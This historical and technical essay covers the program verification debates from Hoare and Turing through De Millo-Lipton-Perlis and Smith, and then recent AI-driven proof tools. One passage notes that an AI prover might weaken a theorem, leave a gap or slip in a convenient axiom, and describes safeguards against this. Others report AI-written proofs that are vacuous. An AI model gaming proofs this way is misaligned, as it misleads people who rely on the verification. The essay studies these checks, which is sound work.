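# Can a proof guarantee what a computer does? The program verification controversy of the 1980s and provable AI safety

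## What does it mean to prove a program correct?

Program verification uses mathematical deduction to show that a computer program does what it is required to do. The requirement must first be written as a specification, which states what the program must do, but not how, precisely enough for logical reasoning. For example, the specification of a sorting program requires the output to contain the same items as the input, in ascending order, and leaves the choice of sorting method to the programmer. A proof of correctness then shows, step by step from stated axioms, that the program satisfies its specification. Unlike testing, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers every input.

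Between 1979 and the early 1990s, computer scientists and philosophers disputed what a proof of a program's correctness establishes about the computer running it. Current proposals to prove AI systems safe raise the question again. The dispute is hard to follow without having seen such a proof, and the standard example is short.

### A division program and its proof

The British computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced a notation for statements about programs in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces the modern form, {P} program {Q}, back to him. It means that if P, the precondition, holds before the program runs, and the program ends, then Q, the postcondition, holds afterwards.

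Hoare's example divides x by y, by subtracting y over and over. It leaves the quotient in q and the remainder in r:

```
r := x;
q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;
    q := 1 + q
```

The sign := assigns the value on its right to the variable on its left. Every variable holds a whole number, zero or greater. The postcondition is that x = q·y + r and r is smaller than y. With x = 17 and y = 5, the program runs as follows.

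| Passes completed | q | r | q·5 + r | Is 5 ≤ r? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 17 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 17 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 17 | no, so the loop stops |

The program correctly ends with q = 3 and r = 2, but this tests only one input. The fourth column, which never changes, makes a general proof possible. A loop invariant is a statement that is true every time the computer reaches the loop's test. Here it is x = q·y + r, with r ≥ 0.

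The invariant holds before the first pass, because r equals x and q is 0. If it holds at the start of a pass, it also holds at the end. The pass replaces r by r − y and q by q + 1, so the right-hand side becomes (q + 1)·y + (r − y), which simplifies to q·y + r and so still equals x. The new r is not negative, because the loop subtracts y only after finding that y ≤ r. The invariant therefore holds after every pass. When the loop stops, its test has just failed, so r < y. This and the invariant together imply the postcondition, for any x and y.

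Hoare broke this reasoning into steps that each follow a fixed rule. His axiom for assignment works backwards. For a statement to be true of a variable after an assignment, it must be true of the assigned value beforehand. For x = r + y·q to hold after q := 1 + q, the equation x = r + y·(1 + q) must hold before it. For that to hold after r := r − y, the equation x = (r − y) + y·(1 + q) must hold earlier still, and this equation follows by school algebra from x = r + y·q when y ≤ r. By his rule for loops, if one pass preserves a statement P whenever the loop's condition B is true, then P still holds when the loop ends, and B is false. The whole proof takes twelve lines, and Hoare called it "excessively tedious", like all formal proofs.

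### A true theorem about a program that never ends

If y is 0 and x is 17, the test 0 ≤ r always succeeds, so the computer subtracts 0 from r and adds 1 to q forever. The invariant holds on every pass, since 17 = q·0 + 17 for any q. The postcondition never holds, because it requires r < 0 and r stays at 17. The theorem {true} program {x = q·y + r and r < y}, where "true" means there is no precondition, is still correct, because it covers only runs that end, and no run ends when y = 0. By the same reasoning, one can prove {y = 0} program {1 = 2}.

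Computer scientists call this kind of result partial correctness, meaning that if the program ends, its result is right. Total correctness also requires that every run from a permitted starting point ends. The difference is large, because a program that loops for ever on all inputs is partially correct with respect to every specification. Hoare wrote that his notation should carry the proviso that "the program successfully terminates". He thought that, apart from ruling out infinite loops, it was probably better to prove the conditional statement and rely on the computer to give a warning when a run broke some limit of the machine.

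Apt and Olderog repair the division theorem by adding the precondition y > 0, keeping it in the invariant, and naming a quantity, r, that shrinks with every pass but cannot go below zero. In the run above, r goes 17, 12, 7, 2. Each pass subtracts at least 1, so there can be at most x passes. Total correctness still doesn't guarantee that the program finishes in a reasonable time. Dividing a billion billion by 1 this way takes a billion billion passes, or about thirty years at a billion passes a second.

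### Checking by machine, and what remains on trust

A person can make a mistake in writing out a twelve-line proof, and proofs about real programs are far longer. Hoare observed, however, that deciding whether a line is an instance of his assignment axiom only requires comparing its form with a pattern, which a computer can do. A proof assistant is software that checks whole proofs this way. The user states a theorem and supplies the steps, or asks the software to search for them. The assistant then breaks the proof down into applications of a short list of basic rules and rejects any step that fits none of them. In many assistants, including Rocq and Lean, a small core program does all the final checking. The part that searches for a proof can therefore be faulty, or an AI system, and at worst it will fail to find one.

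Other tools require less from the user. In *Euclidean division*, Filliâtre writes Hoare's program for a verification tool called Why3. Besides the program, he supplies a precondition (the divisor is greater than 0), a postcondition, the invariant, and r as the shrinking quantity. From these, Why3 derives the logical conditions that must hold, and automatic provers try to prove them. Filliâtre also transcribes Hoare's 1969 version, which he has to mark as possibly running forever. That proof uses nine axioms of arithmetic, two of which turn out to be unnecessary.

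Whatever tool is used, a proof relies on some things it does not prove, called its trusted assumptions. For the division program, the first of these concern arithmetic. Computers store whole numbers only up to some maximum, and machines differ in what happens beyond it. Hoare noted that the program may halt, or the result may stay at the maximum or wrap round to zero. He chose his nine axioms to hold in all these cases, so the division proof does too. A program that depends on one particular treatment needs a further axiom, which he wanted its author to state among the preconditions. The proof also relies on the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the machine, on the hardware that carries them out, and, if a machine checked the proof, on the checker.

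The specification can easily be wrong too, as the division example shows. The postcondition says that x = q·y + r and r < y, but it does not say that x and y must keep their original values. A program that ignores its inputs and sets x to 0, y to 1, q to 0 and r to 0 satisfies it, so a flawless proof could show that a useless program meets its specification. Hoare described his postcondition as necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

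### From Turing to the funded projects

The method is almost as old as the stored-program computer. On 24 June 1949, according to the Turing Digital Archive's entry *AMT/B/8*, Alan Turing gave a paper called "Checking a large routine" at the conference that inaugurated the EDSAC computer in Cambridge. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, reproduces much of the text. Turing began with a long addition of five numbers. Someone given only the numbers and their sum must check everything at one sitting, because of the carries. If the total of each column is also written down, each column can be checked separately, for example 3 + 9 + 7 + 3 + 7 = 29. Turing proposed that programmers similarly write down what should be true at selected points in a program. His example was a program that computed factorials by repeated addition, and he showed that it stops by giving a quantity that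 steadily decreases as it runs.

He also took it on trust that the result would stay below 2 to the power 40. He noted that the result was correct only under this condition, but then ignored it. The factorial of 15 already exceeds that limit.

The paper had little effect. The mathematician Douglas Hartree objected at the conference to Turing's use of the word "induction", and Wiedijk (2016), in *A large routine*, judges that Turing's contemporaries did not properly appreciate the work. The printed version contained transcription errors, which remained until two historians of the subject published a corrected text in 1984. Others later rediscovered the idea. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed in the early 1960s that proofs checked by computer should replace debugging, and in 1967 he and James Painter proved a simple compiler correct. In 1966 the Danish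 computer scientist Peter Naur verified a small program that finds the largest number in a list.

Robert Floyd's "Assigning meanings to programs" followed in 1967. Floyd attached logical statements to the arrows of a flowchart and gave rules for checking that each one follows from those before it. One of his examples was a division program. He required the divisor to be greater than 0 and proved that the program ends, which Hoare's 1969 theorem leaves open. Hoare added a way of working on the text of a program, where the structure of the program guides the structure of the proof. Floyd credited the underlying ideas to Saul Gorn and Alan Perlis. In 1979 Perlis co-wrote the first well-known attack on program verification.

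The first page of Floyd's paper, which Leroy shows, acknowledges support from the US Defense Department's research agency. Military and security money became important to the field as it turned from small examples to working systems. The National Security Agency sponsored the Hierarchical Development Methodology, a method for designing and verifying software in layers, at SRI, a research institute in California. According to SRI's *Formal software methods*, the agency did so because national security software had to be inviolable. By December 1979, users had applied the method to three secure operating systems and a flight control system, according to the trade periodical EDP Analyzer (1979). SRI also worked on a "Provably Secure Operating System" from 1973 to 1980 and on proofs about SIFT, a fault-tolerant aircraft computer, from 1978 to 1987, according to the chronology in *Shelves of Technical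 Books*, a personal page of reading notes. Donald Good's group at the University of Texas at Austin built Gypsy, which Good (1984), in *Mechanical Proofs about Computer Programs*, describes as one large program for writing software, specifying it and proving theorems about it.

The programs that had been fully proved were much smaller than these ambitions required. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, whose theorem prover was among the strongest of the period, used it to verify a fast text-search method, a square-root routine and a way of counting a majority vote. According to *Program Verification*, none of these was longer than a page of code, though the arguments were deep. Progress remained slow. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) said the tools could handle problems with descriptions of up to a few dozen pages, and called full verification too onerous for routine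 programming. Advocates could answer that the method was young and the tools were improving, but the critics who began to publish in 1979 raised objections that better tools would not necessarily resolve. Some of these objections were to statements in Hoare's own paper about the certainty that proof could bring.

*Can Programs Be Verified?* (Rapaport 2012), a bibliography for a philosophy of computer science course, lists when and where the main publications appeared.

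| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1979 | Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis publish "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" in *Communications of the ACM*, the journal of the main American society of computer scientists. They deny that proofs of programs can earn trust as mathematical proofs do. |
| 1985 | Brian Cantwell Smith, in "Limits of Correctness in Computers", argues that a proof shows only that a program agrees with a description, and that the description may not fit the world. |
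| 1988 | The philosopher James Fetzer publishes "Program Verification: The Very Idea" in the September *Communications*. He argues that no mathematical proof can guarantee what a physical machine does. |
| 1989 | Ten computer scientists, Good among them, sign a letter about Fetzer's article in the March issue. The same issue carries five more letters and Fetzer's replies, and others follow in April and July. |
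| 1993 | Timothy Colburn, Fetzer and Terry Rankin publish *Program Verification: Fundamental Issues in Computer Science*, an anthology that reprints McCarthy, Naur, Floyd and Hoare alongside the critics. |

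## Does a formal proof of a program earn the trust that a mathematical proof earns?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that even if a programmer one day had a flawless formal proof of a program, it would give nobody a good reason to trust the program. Mathematicians trust a theorem, they said, because other mathematicians have read its proof, put it in their own words and used the result. They thought nobody would do this for the proof of a payroll system, and concluded that program verification was "bound to fail".

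### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

A formal proof, like Hoare's twelve lines about division, contains every logical step, while a published mathematical proof is an argument in words and symbols that leaves most of them out. Mathematicians assume that someone could fill in the missing steps, but almost nobody does. Bertrand Russell tried in *Principia Mathematica*, and in three volumes he did not get beyond elementary arithmetic. De Millo and colleagues cited an estimate that a formal proof of one conjecture by the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan would take about two thousand pages, even if it assumed set theory and elementary analysis.

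Published proofs are also often wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour conjecture, the claim that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. The proof stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it.

In a second, recent example, two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results about the same homotopy group, an algebraic object that helps to describe the shape of a space. Both proofs involved long calculations. The groups exchanged proofs, and although each badly wanted to find a mistake in the other's, neither could. A third group then produced a new proof that agreed with the American result, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider its own. In an earlier version of the paper, presented at a conference in January 1977, De Millo and colleagues also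 reported that the episode had so unsettled one of the Americans that he gave up mathematics. They concluded that a proof by itself does little to raise confidence, and that a proof made only of calculations can be wrong. The second conclusion bears on program proofs, which consist almost entirely of calculations.

Mathematicians nevertheless come to agree on a body of theorems, and De Millo and colleagues described how. An author first explains a proof to colleagues at a blackboard and, if they find it interesting, writes it up and sends it to a journal. Referees read it, and then a wider audience does. Readers who believe the result restate it in their own terms, which often produces new proofs. Gauss found at least half a dozen proofs of his law of quadratic reciprocity, and by 1979 there were more than fifty. Other mathematicians generalise the theorem, use it in their own proofs and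 connect it with other fields. When Paul Cohen introduced a technique called forcing into set theory in the 1960s, hardly anyone understood his proof. Others then recast the idea in algebraic terms and found more uses for it, and by the late 1970s graduate students were routinely learning it.

De Millo and colleagues quoted an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and said that most go unread. Readers choose the ones that are simple to state.

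### Why program proofs would not get the same treatment

A program proof, by contrast, is long and dull. The proof of even a small program can take dozens of pages, and De Millo and colleagues thought that nobody would sketch one on a napkin for a friend, let alone generalise it. Without readers, a program proof could not gain credibility gradually as a theorem does, so people would have to take it on faith or reject it.

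De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would then know that the program was formally correct, but not how reliable it was or what it would do outside its intended limits. Misplaced trust could even make failures worse. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected none. De Millo and colleagues compared this to the Titanic, arguing that the more firmly designers believe a system cannot fail, the fewer safeguards they include and the worse the eventual failure.

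Their remaining objections would apply even if people did read the proofs.

- **Specifications.** A customer's requirement is informal and a program is formal, so someone must get from one to the other by an informal step. The specification of a real system can also be about as long as the system itself. The payroll of the French national railway had more than 3,000 pay rates. Programmers also revise the program and the specification in the light of each other, so the two stop being independent descriptions that one could usefully compare.
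- **Change.** The requirements of real systems change daily or even hourly, and altering one line can wreck a program in ways nobody predicts. De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to think that a proof would carry over to a program only one line different.
- **Scale.** Advocates expected to prove small algorithms first and then combine the proofs, because large systems consist of small algorithms. De Millo and colleagues agreed that people read and enjoy proofs of small algorithms. They denied that production software is made of them, and cited an estimate that more than half of its code deals with user interfaces and error messages. Looking after a sleeping child for an hour, they wrote, does not scale up to raising a family of ten.

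De Millo, Lipton and Perlis recommended that programmers aim for reliability, as bridge engineers do, rather than perfection. They also noted that, as of 1979, nobody had verified a working system, such as a Cobol program that prints real cheques.

### The replies

*Communications* printed eleven letters that November under the heading *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Most of them praised the paper. Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical software for ten years, could not recall a case where a proof of correctness would have helped. In his experience, testing found the serious bugs, while errors in the specification, which could force a rewrite of the whole system, were discovered only when users complained. He cited a survey of 69 organisations that spent 48 percent of their staff hours on maintaining and enhancing software. Only 17 percent of those hours went on emergency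 fixes and routine debugging. Joshua Turner observed that someone must encode the specification before a machine can use it, and that the encoding is itself a kind of program, so a verifier could show only that two encodings agree.

Leslie Lamport, then at SRI, wrote the best-known reply. He argued that a program without a demonstration of its correctness has the same standing as a conjecture, and that programmers who rely on tests are like geometers before Euclid, who could only try a theorem on a few diagrams. He did not believe that a theorem's correctness is decided by vote. In a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport explained that he had really been protesting the journal's policy on publishing algorithms, which had rules for indentation and comments but required no argument that the algorithm worked. He thought the paper by De Millo and colleagues contained excellent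 observations, but complained that it contrasted sensible engineering with a version of verification that only naive advocates held, though he admitted there were quite a few of them.

W. D. Maurer, of George Washington University, answered in seventeen numbered points. He conceded the most important part of the objection about specifications: one can prove that a program meets its specification, but there is "no way of proving what users want", and errors of this kind usually outnumber the others. He disagreed about change and scale, arguing that a careful modification leaves most of a program's subroutines unchanged, so their proofs still hold. The proof of a main program can also rely on the proofs of its subroutines, so a program with n subroutines needs n + 1 separate proofs. Maurer offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000, but admitted that this would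 not be worth the money.

He answered the objection about unread proofs by comparing a verifier to a compiler, which programmers trust without reading the machine code it produces. This is the strongest of the early replies. De Millo and colleagues had assumed that each proof must earn trust separately, by finding readers. If a machine checks the proofs, people need to examine only the checking program, and their scrutiny of it counts for every proof it accepts.

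In the same issue, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis replied that Lamport and Maurer were confusing algorithms with programs. Maurer had described happily puzzling over a short sorting routine, and they doubted that he would do the same for a report writer in an accounting package. They were probably right about that, but a machine can check a proof that no person finds interesting, so their reply does not answer the comparison with compilers. Their request for evidence was a better point, because nobody had shown that verification caught errors as well as ordinary testing did.

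The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had already responded to the 1977 version in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*, where he called it "a very ugly paper". In his view, the paper described program proofs as long and ugly and concluded from this that nobody would communicate them, while researchers were in fact exchanging elegant ones. He also ridiculed the suggestion that a line of program needs 66 lines of proof, which is roughly the ratio of 20,000 lines of proof to 300 lines of program.

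The paper also affected the field it criticised. Bill (2021), in *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper*, describes an online event at which De Millo and Lipton stood by their argument. By his account, funding for verification fell after 1979 and students were advised to avoid it. A verification researcher complained in the comments that people had lost their jobs because of the paper, and Bill agreed that its pessimism might have been partly self-fulfilling, since people make little progress on a problem they have stopped working on. The slow progress of the 1980s is therefore weak evidence that De Millo and colleagues were right. James Fetzer, who shared their doubts about verification, argued in 1988 that the missing social process was not the real obstacle.

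Thirty years after the paper, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, separated two jobs that a proof does, explaining to people why a statement is true and certifying that it is true. One text had always done both, but a proof assistant can take over the certifying and leave the explaining to people. They also answered the two-thousand-page estimate by pointing out that a checker can use any theorem it has already checked, so it does not start again from first principles for each new one.

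Asperti and colleagues could also point to Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof depended on a great deal of computation. After three years the referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* believed it was right but could not check it thoroughly, so Hales started a project to check it by machine. In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) still thought that De Millo and colleagues had accurately described how mathematicians' proofs differ from the proofs that program verification needs. The Kepler case suggests that mathematics sometimes needs the second kind of proof too.

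### What has happened to the predictions

De Millo and colleagues believed that verifying any system large and flexible enough for real work was basically impossible. The operating-system kernel seL4 is the standard counterexample. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that as of 2009, verifying its 8,700 lines of C had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof in the proof assistant Isabelle. That is 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of program. The ratio is about a third of the one that Dijkstra ridiculed, so the 1979 picture of enormous, unreadable proofs was closer to the truth than his. But De Millo and colleagues were wrong to conclude that such verification was basically impossible, since the seL4 proof exists and a machine has checked it. They were right that it is expensive, and Kleppmann points out that for most systems the expected cost of bugs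 has been lower than the cost of the proofs that would remove them.

De Millo and colleagues also predicted that no community would form around formal proofs, because nobody would want to reuse anyone else's. Users of Lean have since built a shared library, Mathlib, which had passed 1.6 million lines by April 2026 according to *Asking the Right Question* (2026). Contributors use and generalise each other's lemmas, much as De Millo and colleagues said mathematicians do. Most of Mathlib is mathematics, but people who prove programs correct draw on it too. A social process has therefore formed around reusable definitions and theorems, although proofs of individual programs still go unread, as De Millo and colleagues expected.

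Their prediction about automation has held up worst. They thought fully automatic verifiers were "out of the question" and that a programmer would never see the message "VERIFIED". AI systems now write many program proofs without human help, although mostly for small programs. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the largest collection of test problems, vericoding, has more than 12,000. Each problem gives a formal specification and requires a program with a proof that it meets the specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that early success rates were much lower in Lean than in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, or Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. Dafny and Verus leave most of the logical work to automatic provers, while in Lean the AI system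 has to write more of the argument itself.

They have since risen. The system in *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) breaks a Lean proof into smaller lemmas. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, which uses Anthropic's general-purpose model Fable-5 without further training. One copy of the model divides up the work and starts other copies, which try different strategies or prove lemmas and report back. The hardest proofs took more than 300 copies.

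| Test | AI system | Language | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding | All tested models combined | Dafny | 82.2% solved |
| Vericoding | All tested models combined | Verus | 44.3% solved |
| Vericoding | All tested models combined | Lean | 26.8% solved |
| 77 algorithm tasks | Gemini-3-Flash | Lean | 7.8% solved |
| The same 77 tasks | Goedel-Code-Prover | Lean | 62.3% solved |
| VERINA, 189 program tasks | EasyProver | Lean | All proved or refuted |
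| NTP4VC, 600 conditions from industrial code | EasyProver | Lean | 597 proved or refuted |
| AEGIS, 2,000 statements | EasyProver | Lean | 52.7% proved, at 30 minutes each |

The two results on the 77 tasks used different amounts of computing, so the gap between them overstates the difference in method. Ganguly and colleagues built AEGIS because their system had solved nearly all of the older tests. They had an AI system write Rust solutions to programming puzzles, translated these into Lean, and had another AI system write statements to prove about them. The proofs must handle details that a textbook algorithm leaves out, such as numbers that exceed the machine's limit. The puzzles are still much simpler than the billing and ticketing systems that De Millo and colleagues had in mind. Each is a single function that takes an input and returns an output, and the method excludes programs that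 keep a changing internal state.

An AI system pushed to find a proof might weaken the theorem, leave a gap or add a convenient axiom. Ganguly and colleagues therefore freeze the theorem's statement before the search begins, so that EasyProver can change only the proof. A separate program then rechecks the finished file and rejects any gap or any axiom outside an approved list. That leaves Lean's core checker, the approved axioms and the frozen statement as the main things a reader must trust.

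There is less evidence about what happens when programs change. Maurer's point that unchanged parts keep their proofs is sound, and automatic proof should also make it easier to redo the rest. Kleppmann expects AI to bring verification into the mainstream by lowering its cost. But the tests in the table all fix the program, the specification or both in advance, so they do not measure how much work it takes to keep a proof up to date while programmers revise a system for years.

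### Who checks the specification?

A machine check settles whether a proof is valid, but a valid proof can establish the wrong statement, as the division program showed. The 1979 objection has held up well on this point. At the 2021 event, Lipton recalled showing that a program satisfied a specification that turned out to be a tautology, which any program would have satisfied. According to Bill's account, Hoare himself later wrote that the failures of large programs had nearly always come from inadequate analysis of requirements or from poor management.

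AI systems make the problem more pressing, because they can now write the specification as well as the program and the proof. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt an earlier system that asks a model, here Claude Opus 4.7, to write programs in Dafny. On a standard set of simple tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. Of those, 94.7 percent had no postcondition, so the proofs established nothing general about what the programs computed, and only 1.9 percent referred to a separately written specification. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report such results more than the system, whose instructions included an example program without a postcondition. They add that a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification, so 1.9 percent is not the share of useful proofs.

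They give a small example of a specification that is too weak. A program is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but its specification, named MaxCorrect, requires only that the answer be zero or more. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it, and Dafny accepts the proof. Their own system rejects any program whose postconditions do not refer to the specification, but 11 to 15 percent of the verified programs still failed tests withheld from the system. Some of these failures may have causes other than a bad specification.

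In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of AI-written Lean programs, the programming agent Claude Code produced certified programs for 148 of 161 tasks when it worked from AI-generated specifications, but only 56 of the 161 passed the audit from end to end. A specification can also be correct but leave out something that matters. In *AxDafny* (2026), an AI system verified solutions to 52 of 100 programming problems of medium difficulty. After translation into Python, 6 of the 52 passed the original tests, 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. None of the 52 gave a wrong answer. The proofs covered what the programs compute, but the tests also limited how long they could take.

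More machine checking can catch some of this. One method turns the postcondition into a program and runs it on wrong answers to see whether it rejects them, which would immediately reveal the flaw in MaxCorrect. But the people who wanted the program have to say which answers are wrong. *Asking the Right Question* describes a sensible division of labour, in which a person checks the short statement at the end of an argument and a machine checks the long proof. This works for the Kepler conjecture, which a mathematician can state in a sentence. But the statement for a payroll program with 3,000 pay rates is also long, and people still have to read it.

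## If a program is proved correct, will it do what we want in the world?

On 5 October 1960 the American radar station at Thule, in Greenland, signalled a possible missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar pulses.

Thule was the first station of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System and had gone into service five days earlier. A radar measures distance by timing an echo. Thule could detect missiles up to about 3,000 miles away, and an echo from that distance returns in about three hundredths of a second. An echo from the moon takes 2.6 seconds. By then the radar has sent out other pulses, so a late echo of an old pulse can look like a prompt echo of a new one. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, the moon's echoes appeared on the screens exactly as echoes from much nearer missiles might have. It also reported that the radars had met all their specifications.

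Accounts of the alarm differ. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gives the version in which the system reported an attack with 99.9 percent certainty, and notes that in some tellings officers calmly recognised the mistake and in others they panicked. The account by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a once-secret study for the Defense Department, is less dramatic. The system had predicted no points of impact, and both the air defence command and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, treated the alarm as false. Engineers later improved the filtering of echoes. The designers had not considered echoes from the moon, and in none of these accounts was the cause a broken part or a mistake in the code.

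*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with this alarm. Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and taught philosophy at Stanford, argued that proving the warning program correct would not have prevented the mistake. The proof would have compared the program with a specification, and the designers would have left the moon out of both.

Smith wrote the paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, which International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War held in Budapest in the summer of 1985. The United States was then planning the Strategic Defense Initiative, or Star Wars, a shield against nuclear missiles. Smith cited an estimate that its software would need at least 10 million lines of code. The largest programs anyone had proved correct had several hundred lines. Some of the systems under discussion would have made launch decisions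 within seconds, leaving no time for people to intervene.

Computer scientists were divided over the project. The software engineer David Parnas recalled in *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* (1988) that the organisation in charge asked him in May 1985 to join an advisory panel at $1,000 a day. On the other side, John McCarthy suspected in *Statement on SDI* (1985) that colleagues who called the software impossible were engaged in wishful thinking. Smith was the first president of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, according to *Brian Cantwell Smith* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The group grew out of discussions that began in 1981 and taught policymakers and the public about subjects such as the role of computers in defence, according to Stanford Libraries' *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records*.

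### Models leave things out, and actions do not

Smith argued that people who build a computer system first form a model of the problem, a limited way of describing some part of the world, and then write the program in terms of that model. A hospital system that administers drugs might represent a patient by weight, age and sex, and use these to calculate how fast the body will absorb a dose. It would leave out irrelevant details such as the patient's taste in music. The program has no other information about the patient.

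A model has to leave things out, since a designer who tried to include everything about a patient would never finish. Some things in the world will therefore not fit the model. Many traffic lights detect vehicles by their metal, and bicycles often contain too little metal to trigger them. Smith once saw a light turn green for the cross-traffic while a slow tractor was still halfway across the intersection.

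An action, by contrast, leaves nothing out. The drug enters a whole person, including everything the model ignored, such as an allergy. Smith's point is that computers act. They land aircraft and control missiles, so they have effects in a world that is always richer than the model that guides them. He drew the situation roughly like this:

```
program and specification  <----->  model  <----->  world
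                             |               |
                  program–model relation   model–world relation
```

Model theory, a branch of logic, studies how descriptions, such as logical formulas or programs, correspond to a model. Despite its name, it does not study how models fit the world. Program verification grew out of this tradition and therefore covers only the relation between program and model. Smith wrote that nobody had a theory of the relation between model and world. Logicians had developed their methods largely for mathematics, where the question of fit hardly arises because the subject matter is itself a world of abstract structures. Outside mathematics, researchers did not agree on what a theory of how models fit the world would look like, or whether it could be formal.

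People can still check a model by measuring and experimenting, though nobody can deduce from the model alone that it fits the world. Smith described one such check, feedback. An industrial robot that reaches for a wheel on a conveyor belt can use cameras and force sensors to find out whether the wheel was where its model placed it. But feedback helps only a system that can survive its mistakes, and Smith doubted that a nuclear warning system would always get a second chance.

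### Relative consistency

Smith used milk deliveries to illustrate the difference between a specification and a program. The specification might require one delivery to each shop by the shortest total route, while the program would list every turn. Since people write both in terms of the same model, he said, a proof of correctness shows only that two formal descriptions are compatible. He proposed calling this relative consistency, and thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" for computer scientists to call it correctness. When an attempted proof fails, either description may be at fault, and people usually adjust both, as De Millo and colleagues had also observed.

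He illustrated this with a program that splits a number C into two factors, A and B. The specification is A × B = C. A programmer writes a program that tries one pair of numbers after another until a pair works, and proves that it meets the specification. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14 instead of the expected 2 and 7, and it always returns 1 and C. The programmer adds the condition that neither A nor B may be 1. A program that returns −1 and −14 satisfies the new specification, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

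Smith left the example there, but the obvious next repair brings a new difficulty.

| Specification | An answer that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| A × B = C | For 14: 1 and 14 |
| The same, with A and B not equal to 1 | For 14: −1 and −14 |
| The same, with A and B whole numbers greater than 1 | For 14: 2 and 7. For 13: none |

The number 13 is prime, so no pair satisfies the last version of the specification. A program that searches forever when given 13 is still partially correct, just as Hoare's division program was when y was 0. If the specification also requires the program to end with an answer, no program can meet it until somebody decides what should happen with primes.

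Writing specifications more carefully can catch many errors of this kind. *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, an unfinished draft by McCarthy (1989), lists ways a verified program can still fail. One is that the formal specification does not describe what the customer wanted, and McCarthy noted that redundant specifications help. A separate requirement that 14 must give 2 and 7 would have exposed the faulty program at once. Smith agreed that proofs were useful here, because trying to write one forces people to spell out their model and often reveals simple bugs.

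But the factoring example does not involve the relation between model and world. It concerns arithmetic, where by Smith's own account a model fits its subject almost perfectly. The programmer failed to write down part of what they wanted. At Thule the aim was clear enough, and the mistake was a false belief about what could send back such an echo. An attentive reader with a few test cases can find a missing condition on A and B, but anticipating an echo from the moon takes knowledge of radar and the sky that is not in the specification.

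Smith also asked whose intentions a correct program should satisfy. He imagined citizens who want peace, a president who takes this to mean a strong defence, and a defence department that takes that to mean nuclear weapons. Eventually a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two and four volts on a wire. The program may do exactly what the engineers ordered and still not be what the citizens wanted.

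### Specifying a refrigerator

Even careful designers could have overlooked the moon, because it is hard to specify everything that matters. Smith imagined a buyer who orders a refrigerator from an outside supplier and tries to write a contract so precise that any product meeting it would be acceptable. The contract might require an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, at most 200 watts of power, a manufacturing cost below $100 and a volume of half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag could meet these requirements, and so could a machine that weighs more than a ton or one that flings out projectiles when someone opens the door.

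The contract is also too strict. A customer could put a running toaster inside, find that the temperature is above 6 degrees, and complain that the object is not a refrigerator. The customer could make the same complaint after turning it upside down, taking it into space or unplugging it. Any sensible person would blame the use and not the refrigerator, but then someone has to specify proper use, which means modelling the kitchen and the customer as well as the appliance. People who sign ordinary contracts rely on common sense to fill these gaps, but Smith pointed out that computer programs had none.

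The requirement that the temperature stay between 3 and 6 degrees therefore depends on unstated conditions. Designers can write down some of these, for example that the refrigerator has power and stands upright, but Smith thought they could not write down all of them. If he was right, adding detail to a specification brings it closer to what people want but never guarantees that it matches exactly.

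### Simulation, experience and reliability

Engineers who cannot test a system in the situation it was built for often run a simulation. Smith argued that a simulation tests only whether the program fits the model, because programmers build the simulation from a model too. For example, programmers who had forgotten about the moon would also have left it out of a simulated missile attack.

This holds for simulations that designers build from their own assumptions. Tests on recorded data are different, because the data come from the world. If engineers had recorded a month of Thule's radar echoes and fed them to the warning program before connecting it to the command centres, they would probably have found the problem safely. In effect, the station ran this test after it was connected, and echoes from the moon revealed the error within five days. But recordings cover only what has already happened,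 and nobody could record a full-scale nuclear attack, the real test that Smith hoped Star Wars would never face.

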